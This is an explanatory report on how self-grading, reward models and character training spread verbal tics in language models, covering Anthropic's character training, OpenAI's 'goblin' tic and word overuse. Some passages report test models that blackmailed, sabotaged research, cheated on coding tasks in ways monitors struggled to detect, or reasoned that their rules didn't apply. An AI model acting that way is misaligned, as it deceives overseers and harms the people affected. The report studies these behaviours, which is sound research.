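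Even one pass of training can exaggerate the majority view in the data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey answers from two demographic groups in varying proportions. On questions covered by the training data, the models gave the larger group's answers more often than those answers appeared in the data, under every training method tried. Training on 25 rewordings of each multiple-choice question is very different from copying open-ended prose, so this finding does not necessarily contradict the idempotence results.

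Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a political preference, then trained it on a balanced mixture. A second round of SFT restored the balance, but DPO left the model close to its earlier preference. Reversing a strong preference with DPO took a clear majority of opposing answers. This may explain why carrying weights over matters more in DPO, since a later SFT dataset can overwrite a habit that a later DPO dataset leaves in place.

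### Own feedback and outside feedback over several steps

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, studied graders that judge their own work repeatedly, but without any training. A model translated a sentence, listed the errors in its translation and rewrote it. It kept the new version only if its own score for it was higher. The researchers defined self-bias as

bias = average of (model's own score − true score)

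Translations started at 0 and lost points for errors, down to −25. In one example, GPT-4 had to translate a Yoruba sentence about four-month-old mice that no longer had diabetes. It wrote about four rats that had developed diabetes. Both GPT-4 and a human rater scored this −11. After two rewrites, the mistake and the human score were unchanged, but GPT-4 now gave its translation a perfect 0.

Over ten rewrites, GPT-4's bias on Yoruba translations rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, measured against one graduate student's ratings of 50 translations at each stage. Human ratings of quality did not measurably improve, but the text scored higher on an automatic metric of fluency and ease of understanding, so the models were improving the style without fixing the errors.

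To test style more directly, Xu and colleagues also had three models reword another system's translations. Each model then overrated the text more than before. The rewording lowered the true quality, but the models rated it as an improvement. This could reflect a preference for familiar style or a failure to detect new errors.

The selection rule also causes part of the growth in bias. If a grader makes random errors and always keeps the higher-scoring version, it will tend to keep versions it overrated. Xu and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B's bias rose from 8.8 points with one candidate to 20.9 when it picked the best of 32. But even an unbiased grader unrelated to the model would overrate its top pick from 32 equally good translations by about 10 points if its errors had a standard deviation of 5 points.

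The researchers then replaced self-feedback with feedback from an outside model, InstructScore, for five rewrites. Bias was lower and the translations improved. But InstructScore was given a correct reference translation, which the models grading themselves didn't have, so its advantage may come from the reference rather than from being a separate model.

One of Ren and colleagues' experiments also compared the model's own feedback with an outside check. Models had to infer which objects turned on a light, and a line in the prompt about turning off a screen biased them toward the rule "screen: off". Each generation passed examples to the next, while the weights stayed fixed. Some models checked their own rules against the starting examples, while others received feedback from a program that applied the rules correctly. The table shows how often the final rule contained the bias.

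| Model | No feedback | Own feedback | Outside program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 version | 70% | 40% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 version | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 90% | 60% | 90% |

The bias was more common with the outside program than with the models' own feedback. The program did not select against the bias, because the biased rule fitted the examples as well as an unbiased one did. An independent grader therefore does not protect against a trait that has no effect on its scores.

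Neither comparison involves training, and both concern correctness more than taste. An experiment could isolate the effect of self-grading by adding a third loop to the graded and random-selection runs described earlier. An unrelated grader would apply the same rubric in this loop, and the experiment would compare how fast a tic grows in all three. All candidates would have to come from the model being trained, unlike the pairs in the idempotence study.

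Running each loop with both continual and reset weights, and three random seeds for each, would take 18 runs. Another loop could use a frozen copy of the initial model as the grader. If the tic grew faster with a grader updated along with the model than with the frozen one, that would be evidence that the grader's preferences shift with the model's style.

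## Character training in which the model ranks its own replies

Character training gives a model personality traits, such as a warm tone or a habit of asking questions. In Anthropic's version, Claude wrote the prompts, wrote the candidate replies and ranked them, which makes the method an unusually complete case of self-grading in a commercial model. Claude also ranked the replies on how they came across, whereas in most pipelines style affects a grade only incidentally. Anthropic's accounts include no measurement of whether the ranking made Claude's prose more uniform. The argument that it could have is based on how the method works and on experiments with smaller models.

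### Anthropic's procedure in 2024

Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes the method, which the company first used on Claude 3.

1. Researchers listed the traits they wanted, mostly as statements in the first person. One begins "I like to try to see things from many different perspectives".
2. Claude wrote messages that a person might send and that were relevant to a trait, such as questions about values or about Claude itself.
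3. Claude read the traits and wrote several replies to each message that were in keeping with them.
4. Claude ranked its replies by how well they fitted its character.
5. Anthropic trained a preference model (another name for a reward model) on the rankings and used it to teach Claude the traits.

The programmer Simon Willison (2024) commented that in character training the model effectively trains itself. Unlike the original Constitutional AI, this variant works "without any human data", as Anthropic's Amanda Askell says in an interview that Lambert quotes.

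People still influenced the result. Anthropic calls writing and adjusting the traits "relatively hands-on", with researchers closely checking how each trait changed Claude's behavior. A researcher who disliked a change could reword the trait, but Claude still judged which replies fitted the new wording. This checking should catch a trait that makes the model rude or evasive, but is less likely to catch a pleasant phrase that has spread to a third of replies, because each reply reads well by itself.

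Anthropic doesn't give the number of replies per message, the ranking instructions or the version of Claude that did the ranking. It also doesn't say whether the procedure ran more than once, which an auditor would need to know to calculate how much the model's style grew from round to round.

### What Anthropic has disclosed since

Axios reported in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that Anthropic released a new constitution for Claude on 21 January 2026. It replaced a list of separate principles with a long explanation of the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. In its announcement, Anthropic writes that Claude uses the constitution to produce many kinds of training data, including replies and "rankings of possible responses", all of which can help train future versions. Anthropic therefore still uses self-ranking, and one generation of Claude can grade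 data for the next.

Claude also had a small part in writing the criterion. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* credits Askell with most of the text and lists several Claude models as contributors.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method in which Claude rewrites replies instead of ranking them. To build the dataset, Claude drafted and revised messages in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas, and a model instructed to follow the constitution wrote a first reply to each. Claude then rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of the constitution more closely. The researchers tested the trained models in scenarios that offered a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Models trained on the full dataset misbehaved about 1% of the time, compared with 19% when the researchers skipped the final rewrite.

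The rewrite clearly improved behavior, but it also put one model's wording into every training example. The study measured behavior but not style. Counting verbal tics before and after rewriting would show how much of the model's style this step adds.

In the same work, filtering another dataset with a prompted language model reduced misbehavior from 22% to 15%, while filtering with a preference model "similar to Claude itself" did worse. Kutasov and colleagues believe this preference model was poor at recognizing appropriate behavior in such scenarios. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a closely related grader, since the prompted model was also given a more specific question.

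Accounts of the method differ. According to the newsletter Big Technology, Anthropic asks people to write the messages and the replies that show the desired traits, though this may describe a different stage or period. If people write some of the replies, those replies act as anchor data.

### How a mannerism could pass for a trait

What follows is an inference from the procedure, not a finding about Claude. Suppose the trait is curiosity, and a user writes that their bread rises faster at their sister's house than at home. Claude produces two replies:

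- **Plain:** "Her kitchen may be warmer, or her flour may be different. Did you use the same starter in both places?"
- **Effusive:** "What a fascinating puzzle! Her kitchen may be warmer, or her flour may be different. I'd love to know: did you use the same starter in both places?"

Both replies contain the same explanations and question, so they show the same interest in the problem, but the effusive reply also states that interest. If Claude usually expresses curiosity with words like "fascinating", it may rank the effusive reply higher as a better example of the trait. The preference model would then learn to reward replies for stating interest.

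A modest preference could have a large effect. Suppose that 30% of replies contain the announcement and that the grader picks the effusive reply in 60% of such pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the announcement adds

δ = log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

to a reply's reward. In an ideal run of reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of weight 0.1, the log-odds of the announcement would rise by 0.41/0.1, or about 4.1, and it would appear in about 96% of replies. Actual training stops short of that, but the example shows that a mannerism could spread widely without repeated rounds.

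Curiosity has no correct answer to check against, so the grader's idea of how curiosity sounds influences the ranking more than it would for a mathematics problem. The mannerism could also spread beyond the messages Claude wrote for the trait, as the word "goblin" did after OpenAI rewarded a nerdy personality. Anthropic writes in the constitution that training even a narrow behavior often has broad effects on the model.

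This mechanism doesn't require self-preference, since an unrelated model or a person might also think that "What a fascinating puzzle!" sounds curious. Chae and colleagues found almost no self-preference when models rated selections that contained none of their own wording, so if Claude's ranking has a bias of its own, it most likely concerns phrasing. An auditor could measure that bias by running the earlier disclaimer test on plain and effusive replies.

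The ranking could also select against mannerisms. If the trait description includes sincerity, the grader might mark down gushing openings. If every candidate reply contains the announcement, the ranking can't select for it.

### Open Character Training

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published the first open version of such a pipeline in *Open Character Training* (2025). They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to adopt 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and misaligned ones. Each persona had a hand-written constitution of about ten statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

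The first stage was distillation from a teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air. The teacher had the constitution in its instructions and answered in character, while the student answered the same prompts without it. The researchers then trained the student with DPO, always using the teacher's answer as the chosen one and the student's as the rejected one.

This method doesn't reproduce Anthropic's self-ranking, because no grader ranks the answers. Like the DPO experiment on planted traits, it treats every difference between the two sets of answers as desirable, so GLM's own tics could enter all 11 personas. Training a student on GLM's answers without any persona would show how much of the change comes from GLM's ordinary style.

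In the second stage, the student generated its own training data. It answered ten prompts about its character, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography, 1,000 times each. It also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. The researchers then fine-tuned the student on all 12,000 texts. One nonchalant Llama model wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI", a detail that wasn't in the constitution. The stage is meant to produce such details, but it can also make an accidental feature of a model's writing part of its character.

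Most of these texts answer only ten prompts, and the researchers sampled them at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95, settings that favor typical text. Maiya and colleagues found that the conversations had much more varied prose than the self-descriptions, and that including them made model collapse less severe. A developer who copies the method should therefore track the diversity of each kind of data separately.

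### How firmly the personas held

Maiya and colleagues tested whether models would keep their personas when told to drop them. They trained a classifier to identify which of the 11 personas had produced an answer, then asked the models, for example, to ignore role-play and respond naturally. Models with only a system prompt often went back to sounding like a standard assistant. Across the three models, the fully trained versions stayed in character most reliably.

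In another test, the original model answered a question, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 score (1 means that every persona was identified correctly) was higher after both stages of training than after distillation alone.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and self-generated data | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

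This is good evidence that the personas persist, but a classifier can't distinguish a deep trait from a persistent mannerism. If a nonchalant persona put "chill" in every answer, it would be easy to recognize from that word alone. The fully trained models also had more training than the distilled ones, so the improvement may not depend on the data being self-generated.

The researchers measured changes in character by telling a model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, then having GLM identify the trait it chose. The average correlation between the three models' rankings of about 150 traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. The models may have converged because they learned the same character, copied the same teacher, or both.

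GLM, the teacher model, also judged which answers were more coherent, and preferred the fully trained models to the distilled ones in 75% to 88% of comparisons. It was therefore grading models that had learned from its own answers. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge a risk of bias and circularity and recommend using human raters and other judges.

### Side effects on other traits

Training one trait can change others. *Side Effects of Character Training* tested 11 of the released Qwen models with the method from *EigenBench* (2025), in which models judge one another's answers against a constitution. Each judge compares two anonymous answers to a moral dilemma, and the method gives more weight to judges whose own answers score well. For a population of N models, a model with a share *t* of the total score receives

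Elo = 1500 + 400 log₁₀(N*t*)

Training on a constitution raised a model's score on that constitution by an average of 156 points, which multiplies its share by about 2.5. The gains ranged from 15 points for goodness to 241 for sycophancy. Training on any other persona, including the loving one, lowered the goodness score. The researchers suggest that Qwen's earlier training had already brought it close to its maximum on goodness.

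Surprisingly, the sarcastic model gained 140 points on misalignment, more than the 115 for the model trained to be misaligned. This did not happen when the researchers prompted the original model with the sarcasm constitution instead. The judges found the prompted sarcasm openly theatrical, but the trained model's sarcasm read more like the quiet malice that the misalignment constitution describes.

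A change in style can therefore affect more than style, or at least appear to. A researcher could find out which by rewriting the sarcastic answers in a neutral tone and having people judge only the advice. The misalignment scores also call for caution because the method assumes that models which fit a constitution are better judges of it, and according to the study, this may not hold for misalignment.

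Side effects differ between models. *Context Awareness* fine-tuned the 11 personas on data known to cause broad misbehavior. On Qwen, every persona reduced the rate of seriously misaligned answers. The pattern was mostly the same on Llama, but sarcasm made that model far more vulnerable to misalignment.

The effects of self-training can also differ between traits. *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment* tested seven methods that train a model to give similar outputs to related inputs, using 108 models with planted faults. The methods generally suppressed reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting flaws in a task) but amplified sycophancy. An auditor who checks only one trait therefore can't assume that self-training will leave another unchanged.

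### What later training removes

A mannerism matters less if later training removes it. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favor America, and prefer six listed cheeses to six others. They trained it on synthetic documents, then on its own answers written with the constitution in view, and then with reinforcement learning. The judge for the reinforcement learning was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from another family, so gpt-oss-20b did not rank its own replies.

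The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rules. In one experiment, they rewarded them for complying with harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests and the character-trained models to 60%. After 120 steps, the two rates were about equal. The character-trained models usually argued in their reasoning that their rules didn't apply. In the other, the models learned to cheat on coding tasks despite their character training, and some of the cheating was harder for monitoring models to detect.

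The effects of character training lasted better in behavior that wasn't rewarded. After learning to cheat at coding, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as gpt-oss-20b on simple text tasks.

The cheese preference is the trait in this study most like a verbal tic, because it is arbitrary and irrelevant to most tasks. It mostly survived both kinds of later training. The preference for America often weakened, even when the later training didn't oppose it and still rewarded the constitution. So a quirk can outlast a trait that developers consider more important, and they can't rely on unrelated training to remove the quirk. This is limited evidence about style, because the researchers tested one small model and measured its preferences by asking it to choose between two options.

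### Telling a stable character from a mannerism

A stable character lets users predict how the model will behave and makes manipulative prompts less likely to change that behavior, but it would also preserve an annoying phrase. When *Side Effects of Character Training* combined three trained characters with three prompted ones, the loving model stayed loving whatever its prompt. Across all the combinations, the trained character explained 78.5% of the variation in scores and the prompt explained 21.5%.

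A developer can train the intended character into a model without accepting a repeated phrase along with it. Under Anthropic's constitution, the model's values should be stable and its tone should adapt to the setting, so a phrase that appears in every setting isn't part of the intended character. The checks below use curiosity as the example.

| Check | If the model is curious | If it only sounds curious |
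|---|---|---|
| Delete the stock phrases with a script and have people rate the replies | Ratings stay above the original model's | Ratings fall to about the original model's |
| Count follow-up questions about details in the user's message | They increase with training | Stock phrases increase, but such questions don't |
| Tell the model to avoid the phrases | It shows interest in other ways | Its replies lose their apparent interest |
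| Compare casual, technical and distressing conversations | Its wording changes with the setting | The same phrases appear throughout |

A model can be curious and still overuse a phrase. The developer can then suppress the phrase, for example with Paech and colleagues' method, and repeat the ratings to check that the model is still curious.

The auditor should run these checks on the model just before character training and after each later stage. Anthropic trains Claude to respond warmly, but it also writes that human-like behavior appears to be the default in AI assistants, so some of what looks like a trained trait may have been there already. The auditor should also test traits that the training didn't target, since sarcasm training affected much more than sarcasm.

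Interpreting small differences requires a measure of noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes variation in repeated scores of the same replies from variation in the replies themselves. In its comparisons of models' self-interest before and after fine-tuning, the scorer accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability and the models' own randomness for 73% to 96%. Collecting more replies would therefore help more than scoring each reply several times. New replies add more information when they answer different questions, because replies to paraphrases of one question tend to resemble each other.

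## Tracing a verbal tic to its source: OpenAI's goblins

Between GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI's models developed a habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. In findings published on 29 April 2026, OpenAI traced the habit from users' complaints to a particular reward, and then into a later model's training data.

### From complaints to one personality setting

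After GPT-5.1's launch, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. It checked for "goblin" only because a safety researcher had noticed the word a few times and asked for it to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't publish the underlying rates, so the 175% rise could mean going from 4 to 11 uses per million answers or per hundred. OpenAI writes that the level did not look especially alarming at the time.

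The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI broke the counts down by the personality that users had selected. The "Nerdy" setting gave the model a system prompt telling it to be playful and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The number of mentions per response, compared with the rest of ChatGPT, was therefore higher by a factor of

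(66.7/2.5) / (33.3/97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI reasoned that an internet trend would have spread more evenly. But the concentration alone doesn't show that training was the cause. A prompt that asks for playfulness could lead the model to mention goblins without any effect from training, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may ask about fantasy games more often.

### The reward behind the word

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with these words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

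This figure counts datasets rather than pairs of answers, so it is a poor measure of how strong the preference was. Suppose there were 21 datasets of equal size and 16 leaned toward goblins, which makes 76.2%. If the goblin answer won 51% of pairs in those 16 and 49% in the other five, the selection advantage q would be about 0.505 overall. If it won 80% and 40%, q would be about 0.70. In the earlier recursion, ten rounds at q = 0.505 would barely change how often a tic appears, while ten rounds at q = 0.70 would raise it from 10% of answers to more than 80%.

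The smallest number of datasets that can produce 76.2% is 21 (16 of 21). Coin flips would give 16 or more out of 21 about 1.3% of the time, and checking several rewards makes it more likely that at least one would reach that level by chance. Chance is still a poor explanation, because the breakdown by personality had already pointed to the same setting.

It is less clear whether the reward favored creature metaphors themselves or playfulness in general. Comparing answers to the same task controls for the question but not for the rest of the answer, and an answer that calls a software bug a goblin is probably more playful throughout. OpenAI says that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures", but the reward was meant to encourage playfulness, and a general reward for playfulness could produce the same pattern. Replacing "goblin" with "bug" by script and scoring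 the answers again would distinguish the two explanations. The distinction matters for the remedy, because a reward for playfulness could promote some other mannerism once the goblins were gone.

### How the tic left the Nerdy setting

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To test whether the habit was spreading, it tracked mentions with and without that prompt during training. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

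A change in shared weights would produce equal relative growth. If training adds the same amount δ to the log-odds of a rare word in both settings, it multiplies both rates by about e^δ. With δ = 1.1, a rate of 1% becomes roughly 3%, and a rate of 0.01% becomes 0.03%. But anything else in training that promoted goblins everywhere would also have raised both rates together, so OpenAI writes that the evidence "suggests" transfer. A second run without the Nerdy reward would have tested transfer directly.

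OpenAI also describes a second route, in which developers reuse answers from reinforcement learning as SFT examples. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI doesn't say how many examples it found, or how many were answers that the Nerdy reward had scored.

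OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy setting in mid-March, and mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking's traffic fell. If the shares given above held for that model, the withdrawal alone would have removed about two thirds of the mentions without changing the weights. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting but used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, because its training began before OpenAI found the cause. An auditor who watched only GPT-5.4's traffic that spring could have concluded that the problem was over.

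### The fixes and later models

OpenAI made four changes, which act at different points.

| Fix | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Retire the Nerdy setting | How often users bring out the tic | The model's weights |
| Remove the reward | Later reinforcement learning | Habits the model already has |
| Filter creature words from training data | Examples for later models | Other tics, and possibly traces in the remaining text |
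| Add an instruction to Codex | GPT-5.5's answers in Codex | The model's weights |

The Codex instruction, which Willison (2026) reproduces, forbids the model from talking about six named creatures or any other animals "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant". According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt and became public on GitHub before OpenAI explained it. OpenAI later published a command that users could run to remove it.

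OpenAI does not appear to have published counts of these words for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6, so outsiders can't tell how well the changes to the reward and the data worked. It has since made other style corrections, including a 29 October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, intended to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna. Its answers on HealthBench, a set of health questions, were 12% shorter, and its length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2. The update changed several things at once, so the loss of accuracy may have nothing to do with reducing flattery, but it is still a good reason to test accuracy whenever a developer suppresses a habit.

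OpenAI also changed its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. According to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, OpenAI dropped most of the detailed style instructions from the October 2026 version and now asks its models to adapt their tone to each person. Auditors therefore have fewer written rules to check a mannerism against.

### Why an outside test missed the cause

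People looked for explanations of the Codex instruction before OpenAI gave its own. *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes about an hour of tests on five GPT models, mostly with ten answers per prompt. When asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time when it had no system prompt. It also mentioned no goblins in response to an open question about fantasy and adventure. The post took this as evidence that the goblins were not an artifact of training on human feedback, and leaned toward explaining them as a weak state that coding personas sometimes bring out.

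The test looked for the word in the wrong place. The Indian Express article *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* reports that users of GPT-5.5 had noticed it calling software bugs "gremlins" and "goblins", so the model was using the words as figures of speech, not discussing creatures. One commenter on the LessWrong post had asked the model for a wry sense of humor and saw goblins in every other turn of one conversation. The test's sample was also too small, because if a model uses a word in 1% of relevant answers, a sample of ten will miss it about 90% of the time.

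The post was partly right about personas, since OpenAI itself calls Codex "quite nerdy". But probing from outside could not have revealed the reward.

### Self-preference and reuse

In this case, a reward favored a verbal tic, the tic appeared outside the setting where it was rewarded, and training data contained it. This doesn't show self-preference, because OpenAI doesn't say what model computed the Nerdy reward or how closely that model was related to the one being trained.

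Nor does the case show how much the reuse of outputs contributed. GPT-5.5 may have met both the reward and the contaminated examples, and OpenAI reports no experiment that separates them. Four short training runs from one checkpoint could do so:

| | Nerdy reward on | Nerdy reward off |
|---|---|---|
| Creature examples kept | Run A | Run B |
| Creature examples replaced | Run C | Run D |

Comparing B with D would measure the effect of the examples alone, and comparing C with D would measure the effect of the reward. A would show whether the two reinforce each other. The replacements should answer the same prompts without using creature words, so that the topics stay the same.

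Human ratings can also push a model toward a style. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it flattered users. According to Infobae, the company said that it had given too much weight to immediate ratings such as thumbs-up, and that the model had drifted toward insincere support.

### Where "delve" came from

Researchers outside the companies have studied a similar puzzle without access to any rewards. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of mainly biomedical papers, for words whose use had jumped between 2020 and 2024. They set aside words with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", and stopped when they had 50. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 write about 10,000 abstracts from summaries of real ones. Of the 50 words, 21 were also significantly more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals.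 One of them, "delves", had gone from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words in PubMed.

Juzek and Ward next tried to rule out causes. The words were far rarer in news text and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's abstracts, so ordinary training data is an unlikely source. A popular theory held that the words came from the English of human raters in countries such as Nigeria. Juzek and Ward found no support for this in a collection of regional Englishes, but the test was weak. Most of the collection's samples contain only about a million words, and a word as rare as "delves" would often be missing from a sample that small.

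A comparison of two versions of Llama 2 was more informative. ChatGPT's abstracts were about as predictable as human ones to the base model, with per-word entropies of 1.633 and 1.616, but clearly more predictable to the chat version, at 0.886 against 1.051. The versions differ mainly in fine-tuning and human feedback, which suggests that one or both of those stages caused the change. But the abstracts differed in more than the 21 words, so the result may reflect other features of ChatGPT's prose.

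In a direct test of human feedback, 201 people in India chose between abstracts with and without the words. They showed no significant preference overall, but they tended to reject abstracts that opened with "delve", perhaps because they already associated the word with ChatGPT.

A larger experiment did find a preference for overused words. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) first compared Llama 3.2-3B before and after its later training and found that "underscore" had become 29 times as common. They then recruited 400 participants, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. In the 4,039 ratings that passed quality checks, participants preferred the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

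That preference is probably too small to explain the whole increase. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 52.4% corresponds to a reward bonus of about 0.10. Even if one rare word were responsible for the entire preference, ideal preference training with a drift penalty of weight 0.1 would make that word only about 2.6 times as common. Either the raters behind Llama had stronger preferences, or another training stage contributed. Juzek and Ward consider instruction tuning an unlikely cause, but Sun and colleagues showed that SFT can pass on a recognizable style. Moreover, "nuanced" increased the most of any word, yet participants chose the high-scoring abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained that word.

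Human speech has started to change too. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez et al., 2024) analyzed 737,083 hours of podcast conversation and found that the use of words such as "delve" and "meticulous" rose abruptly after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In a separate experiment with 496 people, a brief chat with a model led participants to adopt its words. Recent human text is therefore a poor baseline for overuse ratios, and auditors should prefer text from before the release.

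### Repeating the audit

Another team could adapt OpenAI's method as follows, with additions where the original left a gap.

1. **Collect suspects.** Read complaints as well as word counts, because users notice changes that nobody planned to measure. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* is an example. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes using reasoning models to find failures from the way users respond. Record each word's absolute rate in every model version.
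2. **Find where the tic is concentrated.** Break the counts down by personality, product and type of task. An average can hide opposite errors. Dolan (2026), in *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history*, reports early signs that models overuse the "not this but that" construction in some genres and underuse it in others. Then run one fixed set of prompts under every setting, to rule out differences between users.
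3. **Compare rewards.** For each reward and each dataset, calculate the average over tasks of

   (mean reward with the word) − (mean reward without it)

To check whether a grader favors a word, investigators can report the difference in score between answers with and without it, the number of tasks, the share of pairs that the answer with the word wins, and the share of datasets where the difference is positive. They can also rescore the answers after a script has replaced the word. To test whether the tic spreads beyond the setting where it was rewarded, they can measure it at several points in training, with and without that setting, and repeat the run with the suspected reward turned off. They can then search the next model's data for the tic and related words, read a sample to separate tics from legitimate uses of words like "frog", and trace each example to the model that wrote it and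 the grader that selected it. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI knew what to remove, so this search should cover every model already in training. To verify the fix, they can test the new model on prompts that previously produced the word, without any instruction that suppresses it. They can check accuracy on the same day and compute new overuse ratios to see whether another mannerism has replaced the old one.

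## Choosing graders from other model families

A developer who suspects self-preference can use models from other companies as graders. In the earlier disclaimer example, this would lower the disclaimer's selection advantage from about 0.56 to 0.51, still above the 0.48 with human graders. The remaining gap comes from preferences that the unrelated graders share, so adding more models with the same preferences won't close it.

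### From one grader to a panel

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024) proposed using a panel of smaller models in place of one large judge. According to *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026), that work showed that such a panel can rival a large judge at lower cost and with less bias from any single model. The system in *CoEval* ranks models for a particular use, such as legal analysis. A pool of models writes test questions, answers them and scores the answers, but no grader may score a model from its own vendor.

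A panel works best when its graders' biases point in different directions. In one of Apartsin and Aperstein's tests, GPT-3.5-Turbo tended to give longer answers lower scores (a correlation of −0.18 between length and score), while SmolLM2, a small open model, tended to give them higher scores (+0.23). Averaging the scores of all four graders brought the correlation to 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero. The difference in vendors may not explain this result, because the stronger graders penalized length and the weaker ones rewarded it. If all four graders had favored long answers, their average would have too, even though they came from four vendors.

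Adding graders can also make a panel less consistent. If *k* graders' scores have an average correlation of *r* with one another, the reliability of their average is

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

The two graders that agreed most had a reliability of 0.70, which implies a correlation of about 0.54. With all four graders, reliability fell to 0.40 and the implied correlation to 0.14. But this reliability measures only agreement, so graders that all overrate responses with disclaimers would also score high.

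Apartsin and Aperstein propose giving more weight to graders that agree with the rest of the panel, but the same problem limits this remedy. They added three broken graders to a panel of four: one gave random scores, one gave every answer the same score, and one scored good answers low. The plain average's correlation with reference measures of quality fell from 0.24 to 0.13, and weighting restored it to 0.23. However, when a panel had five graders with the same systematic error and four competent ones, the five received all the weight and the ranking of models was reversed. If most models share a stylistic bias, weighting by agreement would likewise favor the biased graders.

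The evidence for the vendor rule is weak. When Apartsin and Aperstein applied it to their existing rankings, no model's rank changed and no score moved by more than 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. In three case studies with 40 questions each, GPT-4o-mini had been both a grader and a candidate. Compared with the other graders, it favored its own answers by 0.04 in clinical reasoning and marked them down by 0.04 in the other two subjects. Apartsin and Aperstein attribute these small figures to the mix of vendors, but the calculation isolates GPT-4o-mini's own scores, which the other graders can't change. More likely, GPT-4o-mini had little self-preference on these questions for the rule to remove.

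### Averaging, voting and exclusion

Suppose a model from vendor A writes two pairs of answers to the blue-items prompt. The answers in the first pair differ only in the disclaimer, and those in the second only in their bold headings. Grader A also comes from vendor A, and graders B and C come from two other vendors. The scores, out of ten, are invented.

| | With disclaimer | Without disclaimer | With headings | Without headings |
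|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 9 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Grader B | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Grader C | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Average of all three | 7.0 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Votes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Average without A | 6.0 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| People | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

Averaging selects the answer with the disclaimer, because A scores it four points higher, while B and C each score it only one point lower. A majority vote ignores the size of these differences, so B and C outvote A and the answer without the disclaimer wins. Excluding A gives the same result. But all three methods select the answer with headings, because every grader prefers it, even though people like it less.

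Voting and exclusion give different results when B and C disagree, because A then has the deciding vote. Suppose B and C each pick the disclaimer half the time, independently, and A picks it 60% of the time. The majority then picks it with probability 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55, so voting halves A's bias, while exclusion removes it. After ten rounds of the earlier recursion, a tic that starts in 10% of answers appears in 43% with A alone, 23% with voting, and still 10% with A excluded.

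Voting makes a shared taste stronger. If each of three graders picks the disclaimer with probability 0.55, the majority picks it with probability

0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45 ≈ 0.575

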